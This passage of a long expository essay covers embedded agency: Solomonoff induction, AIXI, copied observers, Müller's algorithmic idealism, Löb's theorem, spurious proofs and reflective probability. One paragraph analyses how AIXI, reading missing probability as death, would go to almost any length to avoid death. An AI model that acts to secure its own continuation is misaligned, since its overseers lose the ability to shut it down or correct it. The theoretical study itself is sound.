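The prior has a property called dominance. Let μ be any rival way of assigning probabilities to sequences that a program can carry out, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. The coin tosses might happen to begin with that program, and the chance of this is 2^(−K(μ)). So for every sequence x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

This turns into a bound on errors if one scores forecasts by logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave probability q to the symbol that came loses −log₂ q bits: nothing for a certain and correct forecast, one bit for 1/2, two bits for 1/4. Since the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their losses add, and the total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability of x. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

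total loss of M ≤ total loss of μ + K(μ)

Solomonoff's prior loses at most 100 bits more than a rival predictor with a 100-bit program, however long the sequence. Laplace's rule loses at least 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 symbols of 010101..., while a predictor that alternates between 0 and 1 loses none. If the alternating predictor has a 20-bit program, an agent with Solomonoff's prior loses at most 20 bits on the entire infinite sequence. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

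Sterkenburg separates two claims. The first is that if a computable process generates the observations, the agent's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, so the prior is reliable, but only in computable worlds. The second is that the agent succeeds if any computable predictor does. This follows from the loss bound, which holds on every sequence, including those that no program could generate. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with this prior need not assume that the world is computable, only that competing predictors are. They also warn that bounded loss does not rule out other failures when no hypothesis in the prior is true. The agent's confidence may swing between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may be wrong about the causes of its observations.

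The prior also depends on the choice of computer. One universal computer can run another's programs once it has a translation program of fixed length, so the probabilities that their priors assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant factor. This bound preserves the long-run guarantees but barely constrains the probability of the next symbol. Müller notes that the choice of computer can make that probability almost any number between 0 and 1. Schwarz's agent, which took red litmus paper as evidence that the paper was blue, could have had a universal prior on an odd enough computer. Sterkenburg reports that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

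### The diagonal argument

Putnam aimed his argument, published in 1963, at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. He thought a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise it would hardly be a method. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any computable predictor p, there is a computable binary sequence that p never learns to predict. A program can build it one symbol at a time by running p on the symbols so far and writing down whichever symbol p gives the lower probability, or 0 if they tie. Just before each symbol appears, p gives it a probability of at most 1/2, so these probabilities never approach 1 and p's log loss is at least one bit per symbol. A predictor that runs the same program has zero loss. If p only yields approximations to its probabilities, the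 program can instead write down a symbol whose probability is certain to be below 0.6, and the argument still works.

Laplace's rule initially gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so the construction makes the first symbol 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. The probability of 1 returns to 1/2, so the third symbol is 0. It then falls to 2/5, so the fourth symbol is 1. The resulting sequence, 010101..., defeats Laplace's rule even though its alternating pattern is easy to recognize.

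Adding the missing pattern to the prior leaves the predictor computable, so the same construction produces a new sequence that defeats it. The lamp from the first section works the same way, except that its device has to read the agent's probability every day. The program for the diagonal sequence contains a copy of the agent's rule, so it needs no access to the agent.

Solomonoff's prior learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. The obstacle is that some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far. This total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to rise. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall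 as the computation continues.

One can still define a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which M assigns the lower probability. M loses at least one bit per symbol on this sequence, just as p did, but no program can generate it. The loss bound implies that a predictor with a 100-bit program must lose at least n − 100 bits over the first n symbols, so no computable method does much better than guessing.

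### AIXI and the world outside it

Marcus Hutter extended the prior in the 2000s to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At each step AIXI chooses an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, a number that it tries to make large. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for the action at step k, when the agent's life ends at step m:

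a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ (o_k, r_k) ... max over a_m of Σ (o_m, r_m) [r_k + ... + r_m] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), where the last sum covers every q that answers the actions a_1 ... a_m with o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m

The formula is easier to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weight for a complete history, given the actions in it. The bracket is the reward still to come in that history. Working backwards from the last step, the alternating sums average over what AIXI might observe, and the maximums select the best action after each observation. Kaelbling and her colleagues drew the same planning tree for their robot, but the robot knew its corridor, while AIXI considers every computable environment at once. Since AIXI counts future reward, it will sometimes give up reward now to find out which environment it is in.

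In this formula, the programs determine the probabilities of observations, but AIXI chooses its actions by maximisation and, unlike some more recent agents, assigns them no probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe its model of the world as having a slot that the agent fits into. A program q may describe in detail a room, a computer in that room and the cables leading out of it, but q still receives the signals in those cables as input from outside.

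Nor could q calculate those signals itself, because it would have to compute what AIXI does, and AIXI's uncomputable prior makes AIXI uncomputable too. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, so they exclude AIXI itself and any world whose behavior depends exactly on what a second AIXI does. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, each therefore gives probability zero to the truth about its opponent. Game theorists describe this by saying that the prior lacks a grain of truth. Reflective oracles, which date from 2015, are one answer to this problem.

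An agent that one could really build would still have this problem. Suppose the agent considers only programs of up to 30 bits and runs each for up to a million steps. There are about two billion such programs, so the agent needs far more than a million steps to choose an action, and it is again too large to be one of its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant see this as the main difficulty with AIXI, which shows how to be rational only for an agent much bigger than its world. They are less worried that nobody can run it, since an idealisation can still teach something.

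### Probabilities that do not add up to one

Programs that fall silent have a further effect. Return to the agent that has seen 0101, and add a five-bit program that prints 0101 and then nothing more. Its weight is 1/32, or 8/256. It counts towards the probability of 0101, which rises from 38/256 to 46/256, but it contributes nothing to either continuation:

| What comes after 0101 | Weight | Share |
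|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33/256 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 5/256 | 0.11 |
| nothing | 8/256 | 0.17 |

The probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 0.83. M is a semimeasure, which means that M(x) can be greater than M(x0) + M(x1), whereas for a probability measure the two must be equal. A designer cannot remove all the silent programs, because no procedure can identify them all.

Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the two probabilities at every step so that they add up to one. In the example they become 33/38 and 5/38, the values they had before the silent program was added. Müller notes that the rescaled prior keeps many, but not all, of the original's good properties.

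One can also keep the gap and interpret it. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed reading the missing 0.17 as the agent's probability that no further observation will come, in other words that it will die. As one would expect, the agent becomes more confident of surviving if a fifth symbol arrives, because that rules out the silent program. The reading also has an awkward consequence. AIXI adds up rewards, and a history that has ended contributes no more, so death counts as a reward of zero. If all rewards are positive, AIXI will do almost anything to avoid death. Subtracting a constant that makes them all negative leaves their order unchanged but makes AIXI seek death.

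The missing share differs from every other probability in the prior because the agent can never condition on the event that its observations have stopped. It would have no new observation to update on and no later moment at which to update. A blank display is different because a robot can notice it, and Schwarz would give it a tag.

### Observations of a copied agent

Solomonoff's prior allows for the sequence of observations to end, but otherwise assumes that there is exactly one next observation. If someone copies an agent, it may have two next observations, one for each copy, and then it is unclear what "my next observation" refers to.

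The difficulty appears even before any copying. Suppose a robot has a complete and correct description of its world, which contains three robots of the same make with the same memories. Each has a sensor for red light, and two of the three sensors show red. The robot can work out that at least one sensor shows red, but not whether its own does, because nothing in the description identifies which of the three it is. A robot needs statements like "some sensor shows red", which pick out sets of possible worlds, to talk to other robots that may see different things. To use its own sensor, it also needs statements like "my sensor shows red", which pick out sets of possible sensor readings.

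Now let the copying happen in the future. At time 1 a machine will copy the robot and show the original the letter O and the copy the letter C. At time 2 it will copy the copy. The original will then have seen OO, the first copy CO and the newest robot CC. At time 0 there is only one robot, and it knows all this. What probability should it give to "I will see OO"? Three simple rules give three answers:

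| Rule | O | C | OO | CO | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| split the probability equally at each copying | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| count the robots that exist at the time in question | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| follow the original body | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Assigning probabilities by counting robots leads to inconsistency. The robot assigns probability 1/2 to seeing C at time 1 but 2/3 to having seen C first by time 2, even though these are the same event.

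Splitting is consistent, but it makes the probabilities depend on the order of copying. If the machine made both copies at time 1, each of the three futures would get 1/3. Suppose the robot loses 12 units if it sees OO. Its expected loss is 6 units under the original schedule and 4 if the machine makes both copies at once. It would therefore give up as much as 2 units for the change, even though both schedules end with three robots that have the same three records of what they saw.

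The rule that follows the original body has the advantage that no mechanism moves the robot into another body. But the copy inherits the robot's beliefs along with its memories, so it wakes up certain that it will see O. It then sees C, to which it had given probability zero.

The arguments for conditioning assumed that exactly one of the listed observations will occur. Here O and C both occur, each to a robot that remembers asking the question, so they are mutually exclusive only from the point of view of each successor.

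A universal prior does yield a number. Each of its hypotheses is a program that prints a single sequence of observations, so a program that simulates this world must also specify whose sensor readings to print. Suppose it takes 3 bits to point to the original and 5 to point to the copy. The original then gets four times the copy's weight, and the robot should give O probability 0.8. On another universal computer, the copy might take fewer bits to point to, and the odds would then favor the copy.

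### Müller's algorithmic idealism

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, has based a theory of physics on such cases. He thinks that "what will I see next?" has an objective answer even where a full description of the world does not supply one. In his example, a company will scan a dying patient and then simulate her on a computer, and she asks whether she will wake up in the simulation. Her doctor replies that this is not a real question, because there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later, and there is no further fact for her to be uncertain about. Müller objects that she will undergo the procedure and that something will or will not happen to her, although nobody else could ever check what.

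The theory has two postulates. The first is that an observer's "self state", a discrete pattern, contains everything about the observer at a given moment, including its memory. In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s. The second is that an observer in state x moves to x0 or x1, with the probabilities that a universal prior assigns to the next bit. Neither postulate includes a physical world, so *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) calls the observer "an unembedded pattern".

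Solomonoff used M(b | x) to describe what an agent should believe about a world it does not know. Müller keeps the formula but treats it as a law of nature that determines the probabilities of what happens to an observer, even one that cannot form beliefs. On this view, an insect crawling over the edge of a table will probably enter a state in which it falls, even if it is too simple to expect anything.

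Müller uses the rescaled prior, which has no missing probability. In his theory every state therefore has a successor, and from their own point of view observers do not die. Whether the agent is mortal thus depends on how the prior is read, and the agent could not learn from any observation which reading is right.

#### How a world appears

A theory that assumes no external world has to explain why there seems to be one. Müller proves that, for any computable process μ, the observer's probabilities converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). When they converge, the observer's experience looks as if a larger process with μ's laws were producing it. The lower bound on the probability of convergence is 1,024 times as large for a process whose shortest program is 100 bits as for one whose shortest program is 110 bits, so observers should not be surprised to find simple laws. If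 physics is computable, Solomonoff's convergence theorem also implies that the bit model's probabilities converge to those of ordinary physics as data accumulate.

In unusual circumstances, a person's chances of observing something can differ from an outside observer's chances of seeing them observe it. If someone watching a simulated person, Charlie, puts a giant pink rabbit next to her house without warning, the Charlie on the screen will soon look astonished. But the intervention does not change Charlie's self state, so her own chances are also unchanged, and they favour a continuation without rabbits. Müller calls the figure on the screen a "probabilistic changeling" because it no longer shows what will probably happen to the Charlie whom the watcher knew. For the same reason, he holds that switching off a sealed simulation does not end the lives of the people in it.

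His main application is the Boltzmann brain problem. Some cosmological models describe a universe so large that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of short-lived brains with false memories of a life on Earth, perhaps 10^100 for every ordinary brain. Someone who counts brains should expect to be one of the short-lived ones and to see chaos at any moment. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the number of copies does not affect what an observer should expect. An orderly continuation of an orderly memory takes a much shorter program than a burst of chaos, so the next observation will almost certainly be ordinary. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that the usual reasoning about Boltzmann brains depends on a choice of how to spread probability over copies, and that physics does not determine this choice. Counting also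 fails if there are infinitely many copies, since equal probabilities for all of them cannot add up to one.

#### Objections

Müller's theory applies to every self state equally, which is his answer to the common first reaction that it is solipsistic. If a friend's brain contains enough information about the world, the probabilities of the friend's own future observations will nearly match the probabilities of what others see happen to him, so he and they share a world in every sense that matters to them. The match fails for observers whose states contain too little information, a drawback Müller accepts.

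Another complaint is that nobody can check a prediction about what a patient will experience after a scan. In the 2026 version of *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller replies that the same theory also makes predictions that everyone can check, and that success with those supports the rest. This principle is fair but gives limited help here, because he built the theory to agree with physics in the laboratory, so laboratory results cannot favour it over physics. Its remaining advantage is that it derives the existence of simple laws, which physics takes for granted.

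The dependence on a choice of computer is a more serious problem. Müller counts as predictions only those results that hold for every universal computer. This restriction still allows predictions about the long run, and it may allow them about Boltzmann brains, whose orderly and chaotic futures differ enormously in complexity. But the theory gives no probability for the copied robot's next letter, because O and C are about equally simple and which one is favoured depends on the computer. The same may be true of the patient, depending on how much simpler one of her futures is.

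The bit model also rules out forgetting, because each state begins with all the earlier states. Müller calls this an unrealistic artefact of the existing mathematics and is working on a replacement. For now, the proofs do not cover an observer who loses memories, such as Schwarz's woman with the three chests.

In a paper written with Müller, Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external physical world, disputes both the coherence of Müller's theory and its answer to the Boltzmann brain problem. The two had agreed beforehand that their exchange would succeed only if McQueen conceded a point to new arguments or Müller conceded that the theory needed new resources. They report that it met this standard and that the objections led Müller to develop the theory further, but they leave the verdict to their readers.

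## Agents that prove statements about their own sensors, 2010 to 2015

AIXI is too large to appear in any of the worlds it considers. Around 2010, contributors to LessWrong began to study agents that can represent themselves as part of the world. Such an agent is an ordinary program that runs inside a larger program, the world, and it knows the code of both. It searches for formal proofs about what the two programs will do and acts on the proofs it finds, without using a prior over worlds. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the agent can conclude from the fact that it, or another agent like it, has proved something.

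### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that contains the usual axioms of arithmetic. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number, and T can then express statements about its own proofs. Write Prov(S) for the statement that T proves S. Someone who relies on T would presumably accept every statement of the form

if Prov(S), then S

For a theory T and a sentence S, the conditional "if T proves S, then S" means that T's proofs of S are reliable. Löb's theorem states that T can prove this conditional only if T also proves S.

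The argument uses Kurt Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any S, the method yields a sentence L that T proves to be equivalent to "if Prov(L), then S". Now assume that T proves "if Prov(S), then S". The following reasoning is available inside T:

1. Suppose Prov(L). Since L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then S", T also proves that conditional.
2. T can check its own proofs, so if it proves L, it also proves Prov(L).
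3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of S, so Prov(S).
4. By the assumption about S, it follows that S.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish "if Prov(L), then S". This is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check that proof, so it proves Prov(L). With step 5, this gives S.

If S is "0 = 1", the conditional means that T is consistent, and the theorem implies that if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Everything T proves may still be true, and people outside T can have good reasons to think so, but T cannot prove it.

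### A reading that contradicts the theory

The following example is an illustration, not a design that anyone has proposed. An agent reasons in a theory T that contains arithmetic and the statement that tomorrow its sensor will read either 0 or 1, and not both. T contains nothing about what causes the reading. The designer wants the agent to rely on its own proofs, and so adds one more axiom:

if T proves that the sensor will read 1, then the sensor will read 1

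The axiom refers to the theory T that contains it, which Gödel's method allows. T proves the axiom, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the sensor will read 1. The designer could have replaced the axiom with "the sensor will read 1" and gotten a theory with the same theorems.

Suppose an agent's theory T proves that its sensor will read 1 tomorrow, but the sensor reads 0. When the agent adds "the sensor read 0" to its axioms, the theory proves both that the sensor read 1 and that it did not, so it is inconsistent and proves every statement. An agent that used probabilities and was certain of T's axioms would also have a problem, because it would have assigned the reading 0 a probability of zero.

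In the earlier July rain example, the designer gave the agent a false axiom about the weather and could have found the mistake by checking weather records. Here, the false axiom is the one about trust, and it is false only because the designer added it. Without that axiom, T has no proof about the reading, so the conditional is true whatever the sensor shows.

Trusting proofs about both values instead of only one does not correct the fault. If T also contains "if T proves that the sensor will read 0, then the sensor will read 0", then by Löb's theorem T proves both that the sensor will read 1 and that it will read 0. Since T also states that it cannot read both, T is inconsistent before the agent has observed anything.

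Rebuilding the theory after the observation doesn't help if the agent trusts the new theory's proofs in the same way. Suppose it starts again from arithmetic and "the sensor read 0", and adds the axiom that if the new theory proves that the sensor read 1, then the sensor read 1. The new theory then proves that the sensor read 1, for the same reason as before. The agent can safely trust the proofs of a smaller theory. If T₀ is T without any axioms about trust, the agent can add "if T₀ proves that the sensor will read 1, it will", and the same for 0. But the agent then reasons in a larger theory, and it has no axiom that lets it trust that theory's proofs.

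### Agents that search for proofs about their actions

An agent decides its own action, unlike its sensor readings. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov described agents that use this fact, building on an algorithm by Vladimir Slepnev. The world is a program that takes no input and returns a number, the utility, which the agent wants to be large. The agent is another program without input, which the world program runs at one or more points. Nesov argued that the agent has control even though the code of each program completely determines its output. The agent doesn't know its action beforehand, and by choosing it, the agent settles which statements about the action are true, along with whatever follows from them.

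Slepnev's agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, the outcome is u". After searching for long enough, it takes the action with the best outcome it has proved. Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent proves that it will get $1,000,000 if it takes only the closed box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only the closed box.

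Searching for proofs helps when the predictor is a different program that computes the same output as the agent, because the agent can prove that the two programs agree. An agent that only tried out each action at the point where the world program runs the agent would hold the prediction fixed and find that taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

The method appears to have a flaw, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent does not take both boxes, so "if I take both boxes, I get $5 million" is true, and an agent that proved it would be badly misled. Nesov argued that the agent normally cannot prove such statements, because if it could prove two different outcomes for the same action, it could also prove that it will not take that action. A commenter on the post explained why the agent should not be able to prove that. An agent that proved it would take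 only the closed box could then prove that taking both yields any sum, however large. It would then take both, making its original proof wrong. So if the theory proves only truths and the agent has time for the extra steps, the agent never finds a proof of what it will do.

These agents have no sensors. In the discussion under the post, the suggestion was to add sensors by making the agent updateless. An updateless agent would never add a reading to its axioms, so no reading could make its theory inconsistent. It would still have to prove what each policy would lead to, including policies for readings it will never receive.

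### The five-and-ten problem

Nesov's argument depends on how the agent uses its proofs. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and takes an action as soon as it finds a proof that the action is best. It might find a proof of "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". It would then take the five, and the second half would be true because the agent would not take the ten. LessWrong contributors call this the five-and-ten problem. The proof is valid, but they call it spurious because its apparent claim about the ten-dollar bill holds only when the agent doesn't take that bill.

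Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that such proofs threaten updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai had proposed. A formal case followed in 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 otherwise. A separate program searches for a proof and hands it to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a yields u while any other action yields at most u, the agent does a. If not, it decides in some other way. The searcher looks only for a proof of one statement, X:

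if the agent takes action 1, the outcome is 5, and if it does not, the outcome is at most 5

Suppose X has a proof. The searcher will find it, and the agent will accept it, take action 1 and get 5. The first half of X is then true because the agent got 5, and the second half is true because it took action 1. Hence if X is provable, X is true. The theory can prove this implication, since the argument uses only the code of the three programs. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The searcher finds the proof and the agent settles for 5.

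The theory remains consistent. It also proves, from the world's code, that any other action would yield 10, but together with X this implies only that the agent takes action 1, which it does. As in the sensor example, Löb's theorem produces a prediction. Observation could have refuted the earlier one, but the agent makes this one true by its own action, so no later observation will reveal the mistake.

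A searcher that looks only for X is malicious, but a searcher designed without malice can also find the spurious proof first. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is better must follow this calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and is therefore short. If the designer has the searcher begin with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might even choose the correct action because of the spurious proof.

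### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which says that if the agent proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose the theory proved that the agent will not do *a*. The agent would find the proof and do *a*. The theory would then also prove that the agent does *a*, which contradicts the first proof. A consistent theory therefore has no such proof.

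With the rule in place, the spurious proof above no longer works. If the theory proved X, it would also prove, from X and the world's code, that the agent takes action 1 and therefore does not take action 2. The agent would then take action 2 and get 10, which would make X false. The theory can no longer prove "if X is provable, X is true" by reading the programs, so Löb's theorem does not apply. This requires the agent to look for proofs about its own actions before it acts on anything else, and to look long enough to find them.

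The rule also helps agents that compare actions by conditioning on each one, because it prevents a proof that would give one of the actions probability zero. A comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which describes a later version of these agents, gives this as a reason to keep the rule.

An agent that follows the chicken rule cannot predict its own next action, so it cannot plan around it, though another program with a stronger theory may be able to predict it. If the agent's proof search is limited, the rule only guarantees that there are no short proofs about its actions, and a proof just beyond the limit may still exist. The rule is most harmful when the agent's theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves that the agent will not jump off a bridge, and the rule then makes it jump, regardless of the consequences. If the agent whose sensor read 0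 also followed the chicken rule, it would take whichever action came first on its list.

The later version has no explicit chicken rule. Its agent collects every provable statement of the form "if I do a, the outcome is u" and takes the action paired with the best outcome. A proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0" would do no harm, because "if I take the ten, I get 10" is also provable from the world's code and gives a better outcome. An inflated outcome for the five can't mislead the agent either. If it were the best on the list, the agent would take the five and get less, which can't happen if the theory proves only true statements. Some spurious statements can remain. When the agent provably takes the ten, it can also prove "if I take the five, I get 10", but this doesn't change its action. A commenter observed that the chicken rule is still implicit, because if the agent has proved it will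 not take an action, it can also prove that the action leads to any outcome, including the best one.

This design assumes either a device that reports whether a proof exists or a program with enough time to search for one. It also assumes that every action provably leads to at least one of the outcomes.

If an agent proves that it will not take the five, the chicken rule makes it take the five, which ensures that its theory contains no such proof. No similar rule works for sensors, because an agent that proves its sensor will read 1 cannot respond by making it read 0. The rule therefore protects the agent's reasoning about its actions, but its theory can still rule out something it will observe.

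### Trusting a successor's proofs

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in a theory T that the action serves its goal, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The successor may be faster or know more, so the agent cannot work out in advance everything it will do. The agent instead needs a general argument that any action the successor takes will serve the goal, because the successor will have proved that it does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the agent cannot complete this argument. It would have to prove in T, for every possible action, that if T proves the action serves the goal, then the action does serve the goal. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for every action only if it also proves that every action serves the goal.

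*Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* calls the agent Lucy and points out that self-modification is only one case of the problem. Lucy might learn through her sensors that another agent, Kurt, proves theorems in the same theory as she does and has proved some statement s, without seeing the proof herself. She cannot conclude from this that s is true, although one would expect her to believe s at least as firmly as she believes her sensors.

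One commenter on the post thought the difficulty was just the old question of how anyone can know that they are sane, and asked why Lucy could not assume it, as people do. But Lucy reasons only in her theory, so an assumption that affects her actions has to be an axiom, and Löb's theorem rules that axiom out. Another commenter objected that the argument proves too much, because an agent that cannot trust its later self could not carry out any plan. Lucy could begin a plan, however, if she proved that the whole sequence of actions was good. She could then dodge a falling anvil if being hit would interrupt the plan, but not on the general ground that she will do good things if she survives.

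The smaller theory in the sensor example suggests a solution. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S" for every statement S, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, because it has the axiom "if T₉₉ proves S, then S" for every S. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve anyone. Each successor can also prove less than the agent before it, because its theory is weaker.

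A longer chain only delays the end. One could combine the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory and build further levels on top of it. An agent that reasons in the combined theory can choose a successor at level one thousand or one million, but after that choice only finitely many generations can follow.

If Lucy wanted to express her trust in a single axiom, "every statement that T proves is true", instead of adding a separate axiom for each statement, she would need a definition of truth for T's own language. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory of this strength can contain such a definition, because it would allow one to construct a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true.

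### A probability for one's own probability

In March 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, released a draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI described the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports that the four were dissatisfied with the standard responses to the liar sentence. Logicians can define truth for one language in a second, richer language, but the second then needs a third to define its own truths. Or they can leave the liar sentence neither true nor false, but then many ordinary statements about the language also lack a truth value. The four gave each sentence a probability and added a symbol P to the language so that sentences could refer to these probabilities.

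*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* begins by defining coherence for probabilities over sentences. A model of a theory is a situation in which all the theory's axioms hold and each sentence is either true or false. The probabilities are coherent if weights can be assigned to the models so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the models in which it is true. A contradiction is true in no model, so its probability is 0.

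The agent should also be right about its own probabilities. One might demand that, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

a < P(A) < b if and only if the agent is certain that a < P(A) < b

No coherent agent can meet this demand. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the demand makes the agent certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain of G, and therefore certain that P(G) is less than 1, so by the demand P(G) is less than 1.

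Limiting the demand to complete certainty does not avoid the problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the axiom that whoever is certain of A is also certain of being certain of A. Take a sentence that is true exactly when the agent is not certain of it. If the agent were certain of the sentence, the axiom would make it certain of its own certainty, and hence certain that the sentence is false. It cannot be certain of both, so it is not certain of the sentence. But this proves the sentence, and the agent is certain of everything it can prove, which is a contradiction. Samet's theorem required an agent that is certain of its own posterior beliefs, but this causes no contradiction because his model contains only states of the world and no self-referential sentences.

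Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction of the demand:

if a < P(A) < b, then the agent is certain that a < P(A) < b

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The scheme does not require the agent to be certain that the value is exactly 0.3. The inequalities must be strict, because the scheme would fail if it also covered intervals with the true value as an endpoint.

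The result is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle, applied to the agent's present probabilities. Conditional on its probability for A lying between a and b, the agent gives A a probability between a and b, provided it does not rule out the condition. This can fail when an endpoint of the interval equals the agent's actual probability for A, as with the lamp from the first section.

### The lamp again

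The device from the first section makes "the lamp comes on" equivalent to "P(light) < 1/2" in the paper's language. If P(light) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain that it is, and hence certain of light. If P(light) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of darkness. Both cases are contradictory, so P(light) must be 1/2. For any positive margin, however small, the agent is then certain that P(light) is within that margin of 1/2, but it gives probability 1/2 to the statement that P(light) is below 1/2. If it supposes that this statement is true, it becomes certain of light.

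The proof that suitable probabilities exist for all sentences at once uses the same idea. For each coherent way P of assigning probabilities, consider all the coherent assignments Q that describe P correctly, in the sense that Q gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(A) < b. The aim is to find a P that describes itself correctly. For the lamp alone, the possibilities are these:

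| Probability of light according to P | Probability of light according to a Q that describes P correctly |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 1/2 | 0 |

When P(light) is exactly 1/2, a correct description only has to place it within every small interval around 1/2, so Q can divide its probability between "below 1/2" and "not below 1/2". The middle row therefore closes the gap that prevented an accurate forecast in the first section. If Q had to specify the exact value, the middle row would contain only 0, and no number in the left column would match its entry on the right.

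A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani extends this to every sentence of the language. It applies because three conditions hold. Each P has at least one Q that describes it correctly, and any mixture of two such Qs also describes that P correctly. Finally, if a sequence of Ps and a sequence of their correct descriptions both converge, the limit of the descriptions correctly describes the limit of the Ps. This third condition rules out the gaps just described, and the proof needs strict inequalities to satisfy it. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some P correctly describes itself.

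The agent now has consistent probabilities, but its forecast of the lamp is no more accurate than before, since the device reads 1/2 and leaves the lamp off. The agent can at least learn from seeing the dark lamp by conditioning on it, because it had given darkness a probability of 1/2. The theory in the sensor example instead became inconsistent when the reading came. After the agent conditions, the symbol P still refers to its earlier probabilities, and the scheme does not cover its new ones.

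Even this result depends on the threshold. Suppose the device switches the lamp on whenever the agent's probability for light is below 1. By the same argument, the agent must give light a probability of 1, so the lamp stays off. The agent's probabilities are coherent and satisfy the scheme, but they give the lamp staying off a probability of zero, so the agent cannot condition on what it sees.

### No algorithm, and limited self-knowledge

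Kakutani's theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them, and no program could calculate them. If one could, a second program could go through all sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation, always choosing one to which the first program assigns a probability above 1/3 given the choices already made. This would produce a consistent theory that contains arithmetic and proves or disproves every sentence in its language. Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed that no program can produce such a theory. An agent that runs on a computer can therefore at best approximate these probabilities, and the existence proof gives no method for doing so. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, are algorithms with approximate guarantees instead.

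The agent also cannot know that it satisfies the scheme. The scheme holds for each sentence, but a contradiction follows if the agent gives probability 1 to the general statement that it holds for all of them. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows something stronger, that an agent satisfying a suitable version of the scheme cannot give any positive probability to being coherent. Lucy therefore still has some of her trouble with her successor. If she builds a successor with the same probabilities as her own, she can be nearly right about each of them, but she cannot be confident that they deserve her trust as a whole. The draft left open whether some weaker scheme could both hold for an agent and be believed by it.

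Some philosophers prefer to leave such cases undecided. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth to a sentence that assigns itself a probability below 1/2. This kind of account may establish only that a sentence's probability is somewhere from 0 to 1. That avoids the contradiction, but an agent that treated the lamp this way would have no single probability to use in a plan, and the device would have none to read.

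Probability has nevertheless remained the more popular approach to trust between agents. In a discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for people to work on these problems, one researcher reported losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. To that researcher, results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough, and the probabilistic solutions looked much less suspicious.

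### Weighing proofs against each other

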